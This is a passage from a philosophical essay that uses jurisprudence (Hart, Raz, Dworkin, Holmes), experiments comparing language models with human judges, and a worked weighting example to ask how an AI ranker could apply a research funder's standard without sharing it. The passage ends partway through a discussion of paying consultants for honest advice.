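An example from the philosopher Jane Friedman helps distinguish judging which questions matter from wanting to know the answers. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), she imagines a window seller who wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. Friedman discusses the principle that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to doing so. If the only way to find out is to stand outside and count, the window seller ought to count. A passer-by could understand why she wants the number, and even rank her question above others about the building on her behalf, but he would have no reason to start counting because he doesn't want to know the answer himself.

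In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), Friedman also proposes that people ought not to inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. Other philosophers object that double-checking a belief can be sensible, but many people do lose their curiosity once they have made up their minds. Suppose a reviewer is already convinced that a gene protects malaria parasites from a drug. She no longer wonders about it, but she knows that most of her colleagues are undecided and that doctors are waiting for a firm answer. She can still put a study of the gene at the top of her list, so ranking a question highly does not require curiosity about it.

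Friedman holds that inquiring into a question involves an attitude such as curiosity or wondering, which aims at settling the question. A defender of Polanyi could argue from this that ranking is itself an inquiry into which answers the group most wants, so anyone who does it would have to want to know what those answers are. The accountant who finds mathematics tedious seems to fit this description, since she wants to find out which answers the foundation's mathematicians want. The citation judge, by contrast, had no way to ask about anything the two abstracts left out.

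## How judges state and apply law they do not endorse

The accountant who ranks mathematics projects only advises the foundation, whereas judges apply standards they may not share to people who may object, and then enforce the result. A judge who voted against a tax can still rule that a company owes it, and other lawyers can check whether she was right. Cases that statutes and precedents clearly settle best show what it takes to apply someone else's standard, because the judge doesn't first have to fill a gap in the law.

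### Hart's internal point of view

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described what such a judge has to accept. He started from the difference between a rule and a habit. Most men in a congregation might take off their hats in church simply from habit. If the congregation has a rule that they must, members also criticise a man who keeps his hat on, regard the criticism as fair, and say that he *ought* to have removed it. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

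Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that Hart used the term to mean the perspective of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to conduct, but that the name misleads many readers into thinking it means the insider's perspective. A churchgoer who takes off his hat only to avoid a scolding is an insider, but he doesn't have the internal point of view. Neither does an anthropologist who describes the congregation's attitudes accurately and predicts what its members will do.

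People can accept a rule without approving of it. Acceptance requires a standing disposition to follow the rule and to judge conduct by it. According to Hart, people may accept law out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unreflecting tradition or a mere wish to do as others do, and they may realise that a rule they accept is morally objectionable. Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to get paid.

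This disposition resembles the goal-directed commitment described earlier. A judge who has it will apply the tax law this week and next month, and will look for another way to establish the facts if a witness disappears. She doesn't need to care whether the state collects the money. Hart's account therefore requires more of a judge than knowledge of the rules, but it doesn't require her to have an interest of her own.

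Hart thought that a legal system exists only if its officials as a body accept common criteria for deciding which rules are valid law, which he called the rule of recognition. A research community's standard presumably also depends on some people accepting it, but it doesn't follow that all their advisers and tools must accept it too.

### Holmes's bad man

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had earlier recommended a very different point of view on the law, that of a bad man who cares only about what will happen to him. If Tom is such a man and owes Chris ten shillings, he asks how likely a court is to make him pay, not whether he ought to. Holmes defined the law as the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

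A good enough prediction would give Tom everything he wants, but it wouldn't tell the judge how to decide his case. Bix points out in *What Does Law Claim?* that a lower-court judge may try to predict which ruling a higher court would uphold, but judges on the highest court have no higher court to predict. If they tried to predict their own decision, they would still need some way of reaching it.

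The prediction theory also makes it hard to explain how the highest court could be wrong about the law, though lawyers often say it was. Hart compared the theory to a game in which a goal is whatever the scorer says is a goal. Such a game would be absurd if it had no other scoring rule. In real games the scorer's decision may be final, but he is trying to apply a scoring rule that doesn't mention his decision.

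This objection would apply to a ranker if a group treated the ranker's judgments as correct by definition. It has less force against a ranker that predicts what the group would say, because those predictions can be wrong, much as a lower court's rulings can be overturned. Still, predicting a group's verdicts is not quite the same as applying its standard. Suppose a charity's trustees keep misreading a budget form and rejecting cheap studies as too expensive. An accurate predictor of their decisions would reject those studies too, whereas someone applying their standard would point out the mistake. To do that, the ranker would need to model what the trustees care about as well as what they are likely to decide.

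### Advice from outside the faith

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a way of stating rules without accepting them or making predictions. In his best-known example, which McBride (2017) discusses at length in *Detached Statements*, an Orthodox Jew who knows little rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it what he should do. When the expert answers, both understand that he is stating what Jewish law requires, not what he thinks his friend really ought to do.

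Raz called this a *detached statement*, because the expert, without accepting the law himself, speaks from the point of view of people who do. Lawyers make such statements all the time. A lawyer might tell a client that she has an obligation not to provide an abortion, even though the lawyer thinks the law imposing it is wicked. Raz denied that such statements merely report what other people believe. Carpentier explains in *Legal Statements* that they are supposed to guide the client's conduct, which the lawyer does by speaking as someone fully committed to the law would.

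In 2011 Luís Duarte d'Almeida argued that the notion of speaking from a point of view cannot be made to work. Landay (2023), in *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language*, sets out Duarte d'Almeida's argument as it applies to the rabbinical example. Suppose the friend wants to know whether he may eat a certain dish. Telling him that, from an Orthodox point of view, he ought to do as the Torah requires would be useless, because he already believes that. He needs to hear that the Torah forbids the dish. Nobody believes this simply by being Orthodox, and it is equally true or false for a scholar who does not intend to obey. So the point of view seems to be either all that the statement conveys or irrelevant to whether it is true, and there is no reason to speak from it in either case.

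McBride defends detached statements by giving them a different structure. On his reading, the expert says roughly that his friend ought to make his intention to follow Jewish law and his conduct at dinner consistent. The friend can do this by avoiding the dish or by giving up the intention. The simpler statement "if you intend to follow the law, you ought to avoid the dish" would let a person create an obligation just by intending something, so someone who intended to be a serial killer would be obliged to murder people. McBride's version requires only that the intention and the conduct match, and morality determines which of them has to go.

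On this reading, the statement is also informative, because the friend didn't know what the law required of him. But McBride saves the notion partly by changing it, since Raz denied that detached statements are conditional. Mullins (2017) revises it differently in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*. He thinks that someone who says "you ought" normally implies that he endorses the rule, much as saying "some students passed" normally implies that not all of them did. The speaker can cancel this implication, or the setting can, as when both friends know that the expert is Catholic.

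Swaminathan argues in *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* that the "ought" in Raz's examples isn't truly normative, and that some of the examples only state what a particular set of norms requires. Roger Shiner objected in 1992 that Raz's theory leaves out the personal commitment that the internal point of view involves. *Shiner on 'Detached Legal Statements'* (1995) defends Raz and distinguishes between understanding how people use words such as "duty", reporting a law without endorsing it, and endorsing it. On that account, the expert needs to understand what obligations are to the people who have them, but he doesn't need to adopt those obligations himself.

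None of this suggests that the expert's advice is wrong. If Duarte d'Almeida and Swaminathan are right, the expert is stating a fact about Jewish law, which makes it even easier to see how a ranker could state what a group's standard requires without sharing it. The example is limited, though, because rabbinical law has texts and a long tradition of commentary that the expert can study, while a charity's trustees may have written down little of what they think makes a question important.

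### Commitment to the law and to the job

Raz thought it mattered that a judge orders Tom to pay, while the Catholic expert only gives advice. People can justify their own conduct by self-interest, he argued, but "I need my salary" doesn't justify imposing an obligation on someone else. He concluded that judges can accept in good faith a rule requiring them to enforce such obligations only if they accept it for moral reasons. According to Carpentier, Raz called acceptance for reasons such as self-interest "weak" and regarded it as insincere.

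Hart replied that judges speak *as judges*, from within an institution they are committed to maintaining. When a judge says that Tom has a legal duty to pay, she means that the money may be demanded from him under the law. She can add that the law is good, but her ruling doesn't imply it. On Hart's view, her reason for applying the law comes from a settled practice she shares with other judges. Carpentier notes Michael Green's complaint that Hart never explains why officials should justify their decisions by this practice instead of by prudence or morality.

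Hart seems to be right against Raz, at least in ordinary cases, because a judge's reason for doing her job differs from her reason for ruling against Tom. She may have become a judge for the money, but the reason she gives Tom is that he borrowed ten shillings and the law requires borrowers to repay. Raz's objection is stronger when the law is vile. If a judge enforces a law of persecution for her salary, its victims could say that citing the statute correctly does not excuse her. But they would be objecting that she applied the law at all, not that she applied it incorrectly.

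A judge can therefore be committed to her role without being committed to the content of the law. She can carefully apply whatever law is valid in every case without thinking that it is right. The Catholic expert has neither commitment but still answers correctly. He isn't a rabbi, and he doesn't think his friend's dietary law binds anyone. As Landay points out, though, he may want to spare his friend the worry of having disobeyed the Torah. That adopted aim would give him a reason to check a doubtful passage before answering.

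Commitment to the role matters most when a person has something to gain from a wrong answer. A bad man who had studied rabbinical law might know it as well as the expert does, but he would misreport it whenever he stood to gain. A ranker with no interests of its own has nothing to gain, but it may still have leanings. A judge who is committed to her role will try to correct her leanings when someone points them out. The citation judge would not, though in familiar cases the people who check and retrain it could correct its leanings instead.

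### A perfect predictor in court

Some philosophers think that a machine would be unfit to judge even if its decisions needed no correction. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two creatures that predict human judges' rulings word for word. One is a Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calculates the movements of every particle in a deterministic universe and so knows what ink would have appeared on the court's paper. The other is a "syntax monster", which works out the same text from statistical patterns in earlier writing, including the documents the parties filed.

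Suppose people let the Martian and the monster replace their judges, and each rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The Martian can truthfully say only that particles were arranged in a way that would have led a human judge to rule against him. The monster can cite only patterns of letters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that neither answer even attempts to justify the ruling. Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away. A human judge who explained a harsh sentence by saying that she had missed lunch would also have failed to justify it.

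The argument doesn't set a high standard for machines, since the judge's reason need not be a good one and she may follow rules mechanically. "There is a rule that requires this" is the right kind of answer, even if the rule turns out to be pointless or corrupt. The argument also doesn't depend on machines being unconscious or unable to understand language.

The law professor Eugene Volokh's obvious reply is that the machine's ruling would contain persuasive reasons too. If it matches a human ruling word for word, Tom can read the same justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that those reasons played no part in the decision. If a court reached a verdict by consulting the planets, Tom could object to that method even if someone wrote an excellent defence of the verdict. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that the process matters even more when several outcomes would be defensible, since an outcome is then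 right partly because a defensible process produced it.

He accepts prediction in some other settings. If the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, nothing would be missing, because the economist relies on causes and correlations too. He also sees no such defect if a newspaper prints the monster's prediction of what Anna, its literary critic, would write about a new novel. He thinks the rationale behind a book review doesn't matter in the way the rationale behind a ruling does.

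### Whether AI can only correlate

To apply the argument to real AI systems, Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs the premise that they too decide only by correlation. He holds that all data-driven AI, present or future, learns patterns from past events to predict others. When a system appears to decide what is right, he says, it is predicting what people would regard as right. Better data and more computing power would make the predictions more accurate without changing the kind of reasoning behind them.

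The premise is partly a matter of definition. He grants that someone could imagine an artificial judge whose decisions had a normative rationale, but calls it a fictional technology that has nothing to do with computers or data. This makes the premise hard to refute with evidence, since a system whose decisions had such a rationale would no longer be the kind he was discussing.

He also seems to infer too quickly how a system works from how it learned. Critics object that human judges' decisions come from brain processes, which have nothing to do with justification either. He answers that a judge's reasoning exists at a higher level than her neurons, whereas the statistical process in a computer is already the higher level, with only electrical activity below it. But a network trained to predict the answers to sums might learn a procedure for adding. Correlations in the training data would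 then explain how it acquired the procedure, as lessons do for a child, while the procedure would explain its answers. We would have to test a particular network to find out whether it had learned one. The models that Barman and colleagues trained on addition evidently had not, since they failed on longer numbers, but that doesn't show that no network could.

One of his own examples causes further trouble. He describes a system for moderating social media that predicts whether people would say that a post contains hate speech, and then applies a simple if-then rule to flag the posts that do. Its first step is a prediction, but its second looks like the mechanical rule-following that he accepts from human judges. He could reply that the programmers chose the rule. Judges don't usually write the statutes they apply, though. (He also reports that a system trained directly on people's judgments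 about rule violations matched human decisions better, so the more accurate design may be the one without an explicit rule.)

Researchers could test whether a stated rule affects a system's rankings. They could give the system a charity's rule to prefer questions whose answers would help the most patients, and then replace it with one that favours diseases nobody else funds. They could also alter the number of patients partway through the system's written reasoning. If its rankings of unfamiliar diseases changed as the rule and the facts required, its stated reasons would be helping to determine those rankings.

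Ebrahimi Afrouzi might say that the system was still only predicting what a person who followed the rule would choose. But the Catholic expert could work in much the same way, by asking what an observant Jew would have to do, and he can still answer his friend's "why?" by citing the law. So even if the argument succeeds against systems that use only correlations, it shows that a ranker has to use the standard to reach its answer, not that it has to endorse the standard or have interests of its own.

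### When a ranking decides who gets paid

Some rankings are like the economist's forecast. Tong and colleagues' judge predicts which of two papers will be cited more, and a publisher who wants that prediction doesn't need it to justify anything. A magazine's list of the ten most important questions about malaria is more like Anna's review. Ebrahimi Afrouzi may dismiss the rationale for a review too easily, since many readers would feel cheated to learn that nobody had read the novel. Still, they could read the novel themselves and disagree with the review, and researchers could ignore the magazine's list.

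Researchers can't ignore a ranking that decides which projects a funder pays for. If a researcher loses her grant and asks why, "a model predicted that our panel would prefer the other project" sounds much like the monster's answer to Tom. "The other project would help more patients" is at least the right kind of reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi extends his argument to loans and other non-legal decisions that carry a similar duty of justification, but leaves open whether automated hiring is among them. For grants, the duty probably depends on the funder. A public agency that spends taxpayers' money seems to owe applicants reasons, while a private donor may be free to support whatever she likes. The same ranking, equally accurate, could therefore be acceptable as advice to the agency but not as its decision.

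The significance of a research question depends on what people care about, so a prediction that they would care more about another project bears on which one the funder should choose. Tom's debt is different, because a prediction that judges would rule against him is not a reason why he owes the money. Even for a grant, the prediction is an incomplete reason, since people may prefer a project only because they have misunderstood it. A ranker that could trace how each project bears on patients' needs would give the researcher something to dispute, such as an inflated estimate of how many people have the disease.

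A funder might instead let the model rank proposals and have people make the final decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that this would defeat the purpose in court, because a human judge would have to consider every case afresh. Funders could save work by having people review only a shortlist, but if a model reduced 1,000 proposals to 50, the other 950 would be rejected without anyone weighing the reasons for or against them.

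The funder could also treat the model as a measuring instrument. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has no objection to breathalysers, because the law forbids drunk driving and the device only supplies a reading. The funder could likewise adopt a public rule of supporting the projects its community most wants, defend that rule to applicants, and use the model to estimate what the community wants. It would then be giving the reason for its decisions, as a legislature does for the alcohol limit. But a driver who doubts the reading can ask for a blood test, whereas a researcher who doubts her score could check it only by asking the people whose preferences the model was supposed to predict.

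## Deciding where the standard gives no answer

Tom owed Chris ten shillings under a rule that plainly covered his loan. Judges also have to decide disputes that no rule clearly covers, and a group's standard for research can have similar gaps. Suppose a charity has only ever funded work on common diseases that no drug can treat. We can't tell from its record whether it would prefer a common disease with a fairly good treatment or a rare disease with none. Legal philosophers disagree about what a judge does when the law has such a gap, especially about whether she has to rely on her own convictions.

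### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. The people who made the rule probably never thought about toy cars. Hart held that every general rule has unclear cases, and that a judge has discretion in deciding them. In his view, she should consider the rule's purpose, such as keeping the park quiet, and choose sensibly, but she is then making a little new law. Another judge could choose differently without misreading the rule.

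The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that even in hard cases, judges are looking for law that already exists. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. A young man had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court still refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that the judges treated this principle as already binding, even though no statute contained it.

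In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin argued that a judge should look for an interpretation that fits past decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them. If several do, she must choose the one that shows those decisions in their best moral light. He compared her to a novelist continuing a book that other people began. The earlier chapters rule out many continuations but leave several open, and the novelist should write the one that makes the best novel. Just as the novelist needs a view about what makes a novel good, the judge needs convictions about justice to find the best interpretation.

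The charity's record fits both the rule "help the most patients" and the rule "help patients who have no other treatment". Hart would presumably say that the charity hasn't yet decided between them, so a ranker that picks one is making policy on its behalf. For Dworkin, the record would favour whichever rule makes the charity's past work more admirable, and the ranker would have to judge which one does.

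Dworkin objected that if Hart is right, the losing side in a hard case loses because of law that did not exist when it acted, which seems unfair. Hart replied in a postscript to *The Concept of Law* that principles also leave some cases unsettled, so a judge will sometimes have to make law, however carefully she interprets the existing law. Dworkin's objection has less force for research funding. Tom is entitled to keep his money unless existing law requires him to hand it over, but hardly any researcher is entitled to a grant, so a charity can make its policy as it goes without wronging anyone.

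Dworkin's judge comes closer than Hart's to having an interest of her own. She needs no stake in who wins, but she must have moral convictions and act on them. A ranker might try to rely instead on the trustees' convictions about which rule makes the charity's work admirable. Dworkin would not let a judge rely on other people's convictions, because what people believe about justice may be false. But the charity's standard belongs to its trustees, so a ranker has more reason to use their convictions than its own. The trustees may still disagree, or may have no convictions about a choice they have never faced.

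Convictions are also hard to check from the outside. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which applies legal theory to AI, criticizes Dworkin for offering no way out of the "black box" of human thinking, since a judge may decide first and justify the decision afterwards. Experiments can at least show which features of a case change the decision.

### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

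Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains that this was a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, although the difference was legally irrelevant. The briefs also varied in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent was weak, so the judges had some discretion. Law professors surveyed still predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

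Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, and compared it with 31 of the judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which is how the professors had expected judges to behave. The judges showed the opposite pattern, whereas law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

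They argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They add, in a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes with amusement, that GPT-4o must be the worse judge, since it decided like a student and students are presumably worse at judging than professionals. This doesn't follow, because professionals may be better overall and still do worse in one respect, which might be going easier on a defendant because the briefs made him likeable. The experiment shows that something besides precedent influenced the judges, but it can't show that they were seeking the morally best interpretation, as Dworkin wanted judges to do.

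### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment used a case with a clearer legal answer. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide a lawsuit over a fictitious car accident. Each judge hypothetically sat in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The accident happened in one of those two states, and both parties lived in the other. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

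Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a more flexible standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, a judge in Wyoming should apply Kansas law. A judge in South Dakota has more to weigh, but the parties' shared home favors Nebraska law.

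In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same problem to OpenAI's GPT-5. It reached the legally correct result every time, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they warn that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

Discretion can't explain all the judges' departures, because Wyoming's rule leaves little room for it. In a summary of their results that Lutzi (2023) published, Klerman and Spamann say the judges were less predictable than expected, even under seemingly clear rules. They detected some bias towards plaintiffs but none towards the more sympathetic party. Judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule instead, which looks more like habit than a search for justice.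 According to a 2021 version of the paper, many judges also awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Some of them may have thought the cap unfair.

So the judges' 48% probably reflects a mix of mistakes, old habits and a sense of fairness, and only the sense of fairness would be a reason to want a ranker to behave like them. GPT-5's perfect record is good evidence that a model can apply someone else's rule accurately, but it doesn't show what a model would do in cases where the rule gives no answer. Every version of the case had a correct answer, and the researchers needed one to score the responses.

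In a lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggests that models follow rules so closely because they learn the "official story" of law from judges' published opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out much of what moved the judges. Research funding has an official story too. A panel may write that it chose a project for its benefit to patients when it really chose between two equally good projects by considering which team had been unlucky the year before. A ranker given only the panel's reports would learn how the panel justifies its close decisions, but might not learn how it makes them.

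### Law or justice, but seldom a balance

A judge in a hard case often has to give weight to both the rule and the circumstances. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether models do this. They ran six experiments with short written cases in which applying the rule conflicted with doing justice, and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

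The human participants balanced law and justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models.

Katz and Zamir also asked the models to predict what judges would decide. If a model had accurately represented how judges balance law and justice, and had been strict only because it took "follow the law" literally, its predictions should have been much closer to judges' decisions. The models became somewhat less rigid but remained far more rigid than people, so they seem to have represented poorly how people strike that balance. Trehan and Chopra's models also did not improve much when asked to predict researchers' choices instead of making their own.

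The models' answers also varied much less than people's did. Katz and Zamir consider this mostly an advantage, since a litigant's fate shouldn't depend on which judge she gets, but they discuss its drawbacks too. One drawback for a ranker is losing the information that disagreement provides. If half of a charity's trustees prefer one project and half prefer another, the charity's standard probably doesn't settle the choice. A model that picks the same project every time hides this, and people could easily mistake its consistency for confidence that the standard does settle it.

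All three models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones don't all err toward rigidity. *JusticeAxis* (2026) classifies a model's legal judgments by whether they come closest to a reference judgment, to rigid application of the rules, or to discretion with no basis in law. Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest to the reference judgment in 90.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84.4%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, did so in only 34.4%, and its judgments came closest to baseless discretion (45.3%) more often than to rigidity (20.3%).

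The benchmark also includes a system that lets a model search for relevant law. With it, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B's share of judgments near the reference rose from 54.7% to 80.5%. All of the improvement came from a drop in baseless discretion, from 30.5% to 1.6%, while rigid judgments rose slightly, from 14.8% to 18.0%. More information about the law evidently kept the model from inventing grounds for its decisions but didn't teach it when to soften a rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave rigid judgments less often than Qwen did with search (5.5% and 11.7%), so rigidity doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of language models. But these results depend on a reference judgment, and a group that has never decided between two kinds of project can't supply one.

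### An ideal that no record contains

Kitcher's account of significance seems to fill such gaps, because under it the ranker should choose whatever an ideal deliberation would choose. Dale Jamieson describes the steps in *Science's Social Responsibility* (2002), a review of Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. People with different preferences learn the relevant facts and revise what they want, out of respect for one another and in the hope of reaching a consensus. They decide which problems they want addressed and how much weight to give each. Impartial experts estimate how likely research is to deliver the results people want. A disinterested arbitrator then draws up possible research agendas, and the deliberators vote for the one that best reflects the community's wishes.

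The meeting is imaginary, so a preference model has no record of the deliberators' votes to learn from. It has to work out how real people's preferences would change under conditions that none of them has experienced. Richardson's review of Kitcher's later book *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) describes Kitcher's proposal for citizen juries, whose members would go behind the scenes of science, receive some teaching and report back to their communities. Such juries could give a model indirect evidence of how people's priorities shift when they know more, but the model would still have to extrapolate from a few weeks of teaching to an ideal discussion.

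When someone extrapolates this far, it is hard to keep her own values out of the result. Jamieson suspects that Kitcher didn't manage it. Kitcher believes that well-ordered science would not make the worst-off people worse off. Jamieson imagines a policy that would bring enormous benefits to everyone except the very worst off, who would hardly notice their loss. He sees nothing to stop ideal deliberators from adopting it, unless one assumes in advance that they wouldn't. Kitcher also claims that certain points would have to figure in any ideal deliberation, and Richardson similarly asks whether this is just an elaborate way of saying that the points are obviously important.

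A ranker could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If it favoured research on computers and then imagined an ideal discussion, its imaginary citizens might come to favour that research too. The ranking would then appear to have the support of informed, respectful citizens, but nobody could check it with them because they don't exist.

The later book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, specifies the ideal more fully. According to Brown's review, the conversation includes all human beings, present and future, and perhaps animals that can feel. The participants engage with one another perfectly and aim to give everyone a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. These conditions give the ranker more to work with and would probably exclude Jamieson's policy, but only because Kitcher has now included equality among them. Someone who cared most about total welfare, or about knowledge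 for its own sake, could describe a different ideal conversation and get a different agenda.

Even if everyone agreed on what the ideal deliberators would choose, that wouldn't show that science should follow their choice. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues in *Kitcher on well-ordered science* (2013) that neither Kitcher's own arguments nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify accepting the ideal. The traditional arguments might not carry over because the deliberation is imaginary. Having a say in a real vote may give people a reason to accept a result they dislike, and elections let them remove those who govern badly, but nobody has a say in a hypothetical vote or can remove its majority. If Keren is right, even a ranker that predicted the ideal deliberation perfectly would not give people a reason to accept the outcome as their standard.

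Choosing how to idealise therefore seems to be at least partly a value judgment. Facts can settle what people would want if they knew more about malaria, but not whether future people get a vote or whether a bare majority is enough. Similarly, the legal paper *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) argues that using AI to interpret the US Constitution only moves value judgments to another stage, such as choosing what to ask the model.

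But someone other than the ranker can make the judgment. A charity's trustees, for example, could decide whether future patients count and tell the ranker. If they haven't decided, the ranker could work out the ranking both ways. Where the two rankings agree, nobody has to choose between the ideals.

### Ranking without filling the gap

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a foundation cares about relieving illness and about deep explanations, but has never settled how much each matters compared with the other. It is considering three questions and scores each from 0 to 10, first on relief of illness and then on depth of explanation:

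- A: How does a malaria parasite resist a drug? (9, 5)
- B: How do bacteria defend themselves against viruses? (4, 4)
- C: How does a single cell grow into a whole animal? (3, 9)

If relief of illness has weight w, and depth has the remaining weight, a question's total is

total = w × (relief of illness) + (1 − w) × (depth of explanation)

The ranker doesn't choose a weight. It tries several that people in the foundation might reasonably defend.

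| Weights (illness / depth) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

A and C both beat B under every weighting, so the ranker can put B last. A beats C under the first two weightings and loses under the third. They tie when w is 0.4, so the choice between them depends on whether relief of illness should have more than 40% of the weight. The ranker can report this to the foundation and let its members decide.

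Using equal weights to settle the ranking, which would put A first, is as much a policy choice as using any others. Counting the weightings under which A wins isn't neutral either, because adding a row for weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would turn its two-to-one lead into a tie. A model could also predict the weight that the foundation's members would choose on average, but if they haven't yet made up their minds, the prediction would settle the matter before they had discussed it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen raise a similar objection to judges asking language models for the ordinary meaning of a law. They argue that a prediction of many people's subjective judgments then replaces the decision the judge was supposed to make.

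This procedure fits Hart's view that where a standard gives no answer, the people with authority over it make new policy. Dworkin might reply that the ranker gave up too soon, since the foundation's past grants may make more sense on one weighting than on another. The ranker should check this and, if the grants clearly favour a weighting above 0.4, say so. But if the grants fit weightings above and below 0.4 equally well, only a conviction about what the foundation ought to value could settle the choice, and the foundation's members have more right than the ranker to act on their convictions.

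Their answer can also settle later cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes how decisions in particular cases gradually fill in the meaning of a general law while leaving room for people to disagree about values. If the foundation chooses A over C, it has in effect decided that w is above 0.4. Suppose two more questions arrive, D with scores of 8 and 3 and E with scores of 3 and 6. Before that choice, the ranker would have had to ask about this pair too, because E wins by 5.1 to 4.5 when w is 0.3. Now it can put D first, because D wins whenever w is above 0.375. This works only if the members chose A for its scores. If they chose it because a donor once had malaria, their choice would be no evidence about w. Courts reduce this risk by giving written reasons with their decisions, and the foundation could do the same.

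If the ranker leaves gaps open, the foundation gets an incomplete ranking, and its members have to spend time completing it. If the foundation can afford two projects, it can fund A and C without deciding which is better, but if it can afford only one, it has to make the decision it hoped to leave to the ranker. Adding criteria leaves more gaps. If scores on different criteria were unrelated, one of two questions would beat the other on both of two criteria half the time, but on all of five criteria only one time in 16. Real scores are probably correlated to some extent, and the ranker can ignore absurd weightings, so it would be able to order more pairs than that. But a long list of criteria could still leave it unable to order most of the questions near the top, where the foundation most needs help.

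Someone also has to decide which weightings are absurd. A beats B under any weights because it scores higher on both criteria, but C beats B only while relief of illness has less than five-sixths of the weight. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, C scores 3.6 and comes last. A foundation that excludes such weights has made a value judgment, though a less demanding one than fixing w exactly. If its members refuse to trade patients' health for explanations at any exchange rate, no weights will represent their view.

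The scores could also be wrong, and trying different weights won't reveal the error. In the example, B comes last under all three weightings, but research on how bacteria defend themselves against viruses led to CRISPR gene editing, which doctors now use to treat sickle-cell disease and researchers use across much of biology. A foundation scoring the question in the 1990s could hardly have known this. To rank B higher, it would have had to give B a much higher score for relief of illness, or add a third criterion for questions that might give researchers a new tool. Without either change, every weighting puts B last, so the ranker has no disagreement to report.

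## How consultants and surrogates serve someone else's ends

A foundation that ranked research on bacterial defences last would want its adviser to notice that it had overlooked something in its scoring. She would have to understand what the foundation hoped for, or she wouldn't know that a new tool for treating disease would count. She would also need some sign that there was a mistake, and a reason to look for it when she could simply hand over the list and send her bill.

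The accountant who ranks mathematics projects learns the mathematicians' aims and corrects her list because she wants her fee, and perhaps also because she hopes they will recommend her and takes some pride in doing a job properly. These are her own interests, though none is an interest in prime numbers. Most consultants probably likewise adopt a client's aim because it serves aims they already had.

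The same interests can distort her advice. If the foundation pays her by the hour, she gains from finding more to look into. If she hopes for another contract, she may tell the mathematicians what they already believe. She might build an elaborate scoring method out of pride when a page of notes would serve them better. A flat fee removes the temptation to pad her hours, but it gives her a reason to rush, since she earns the same for an afternoon's work as for a month's.

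### Paying for advice

Economists describe this as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how it went. The foundation can't see how carefully the accountant read the proposals or what she concluded from them. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) show in *Buying Opinions* that even when a contract can specify neither, payment can induce an agent to acquire whatever information the principal wants and report it honestly. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can sometimes do as well as one who could watch the agent work. This happens when the principal doesn't ask the agent to learn too much, when information is easy enough to acquire, or when the penalties can be large enough.

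A standard payment rule gives an idea of how this is possible. Suppose a charity asks a consultant for the probability, p, that a malaria drug will pass its trial, and later pays her, in dollars,

payment = 100 × (1 − (x − p)²)

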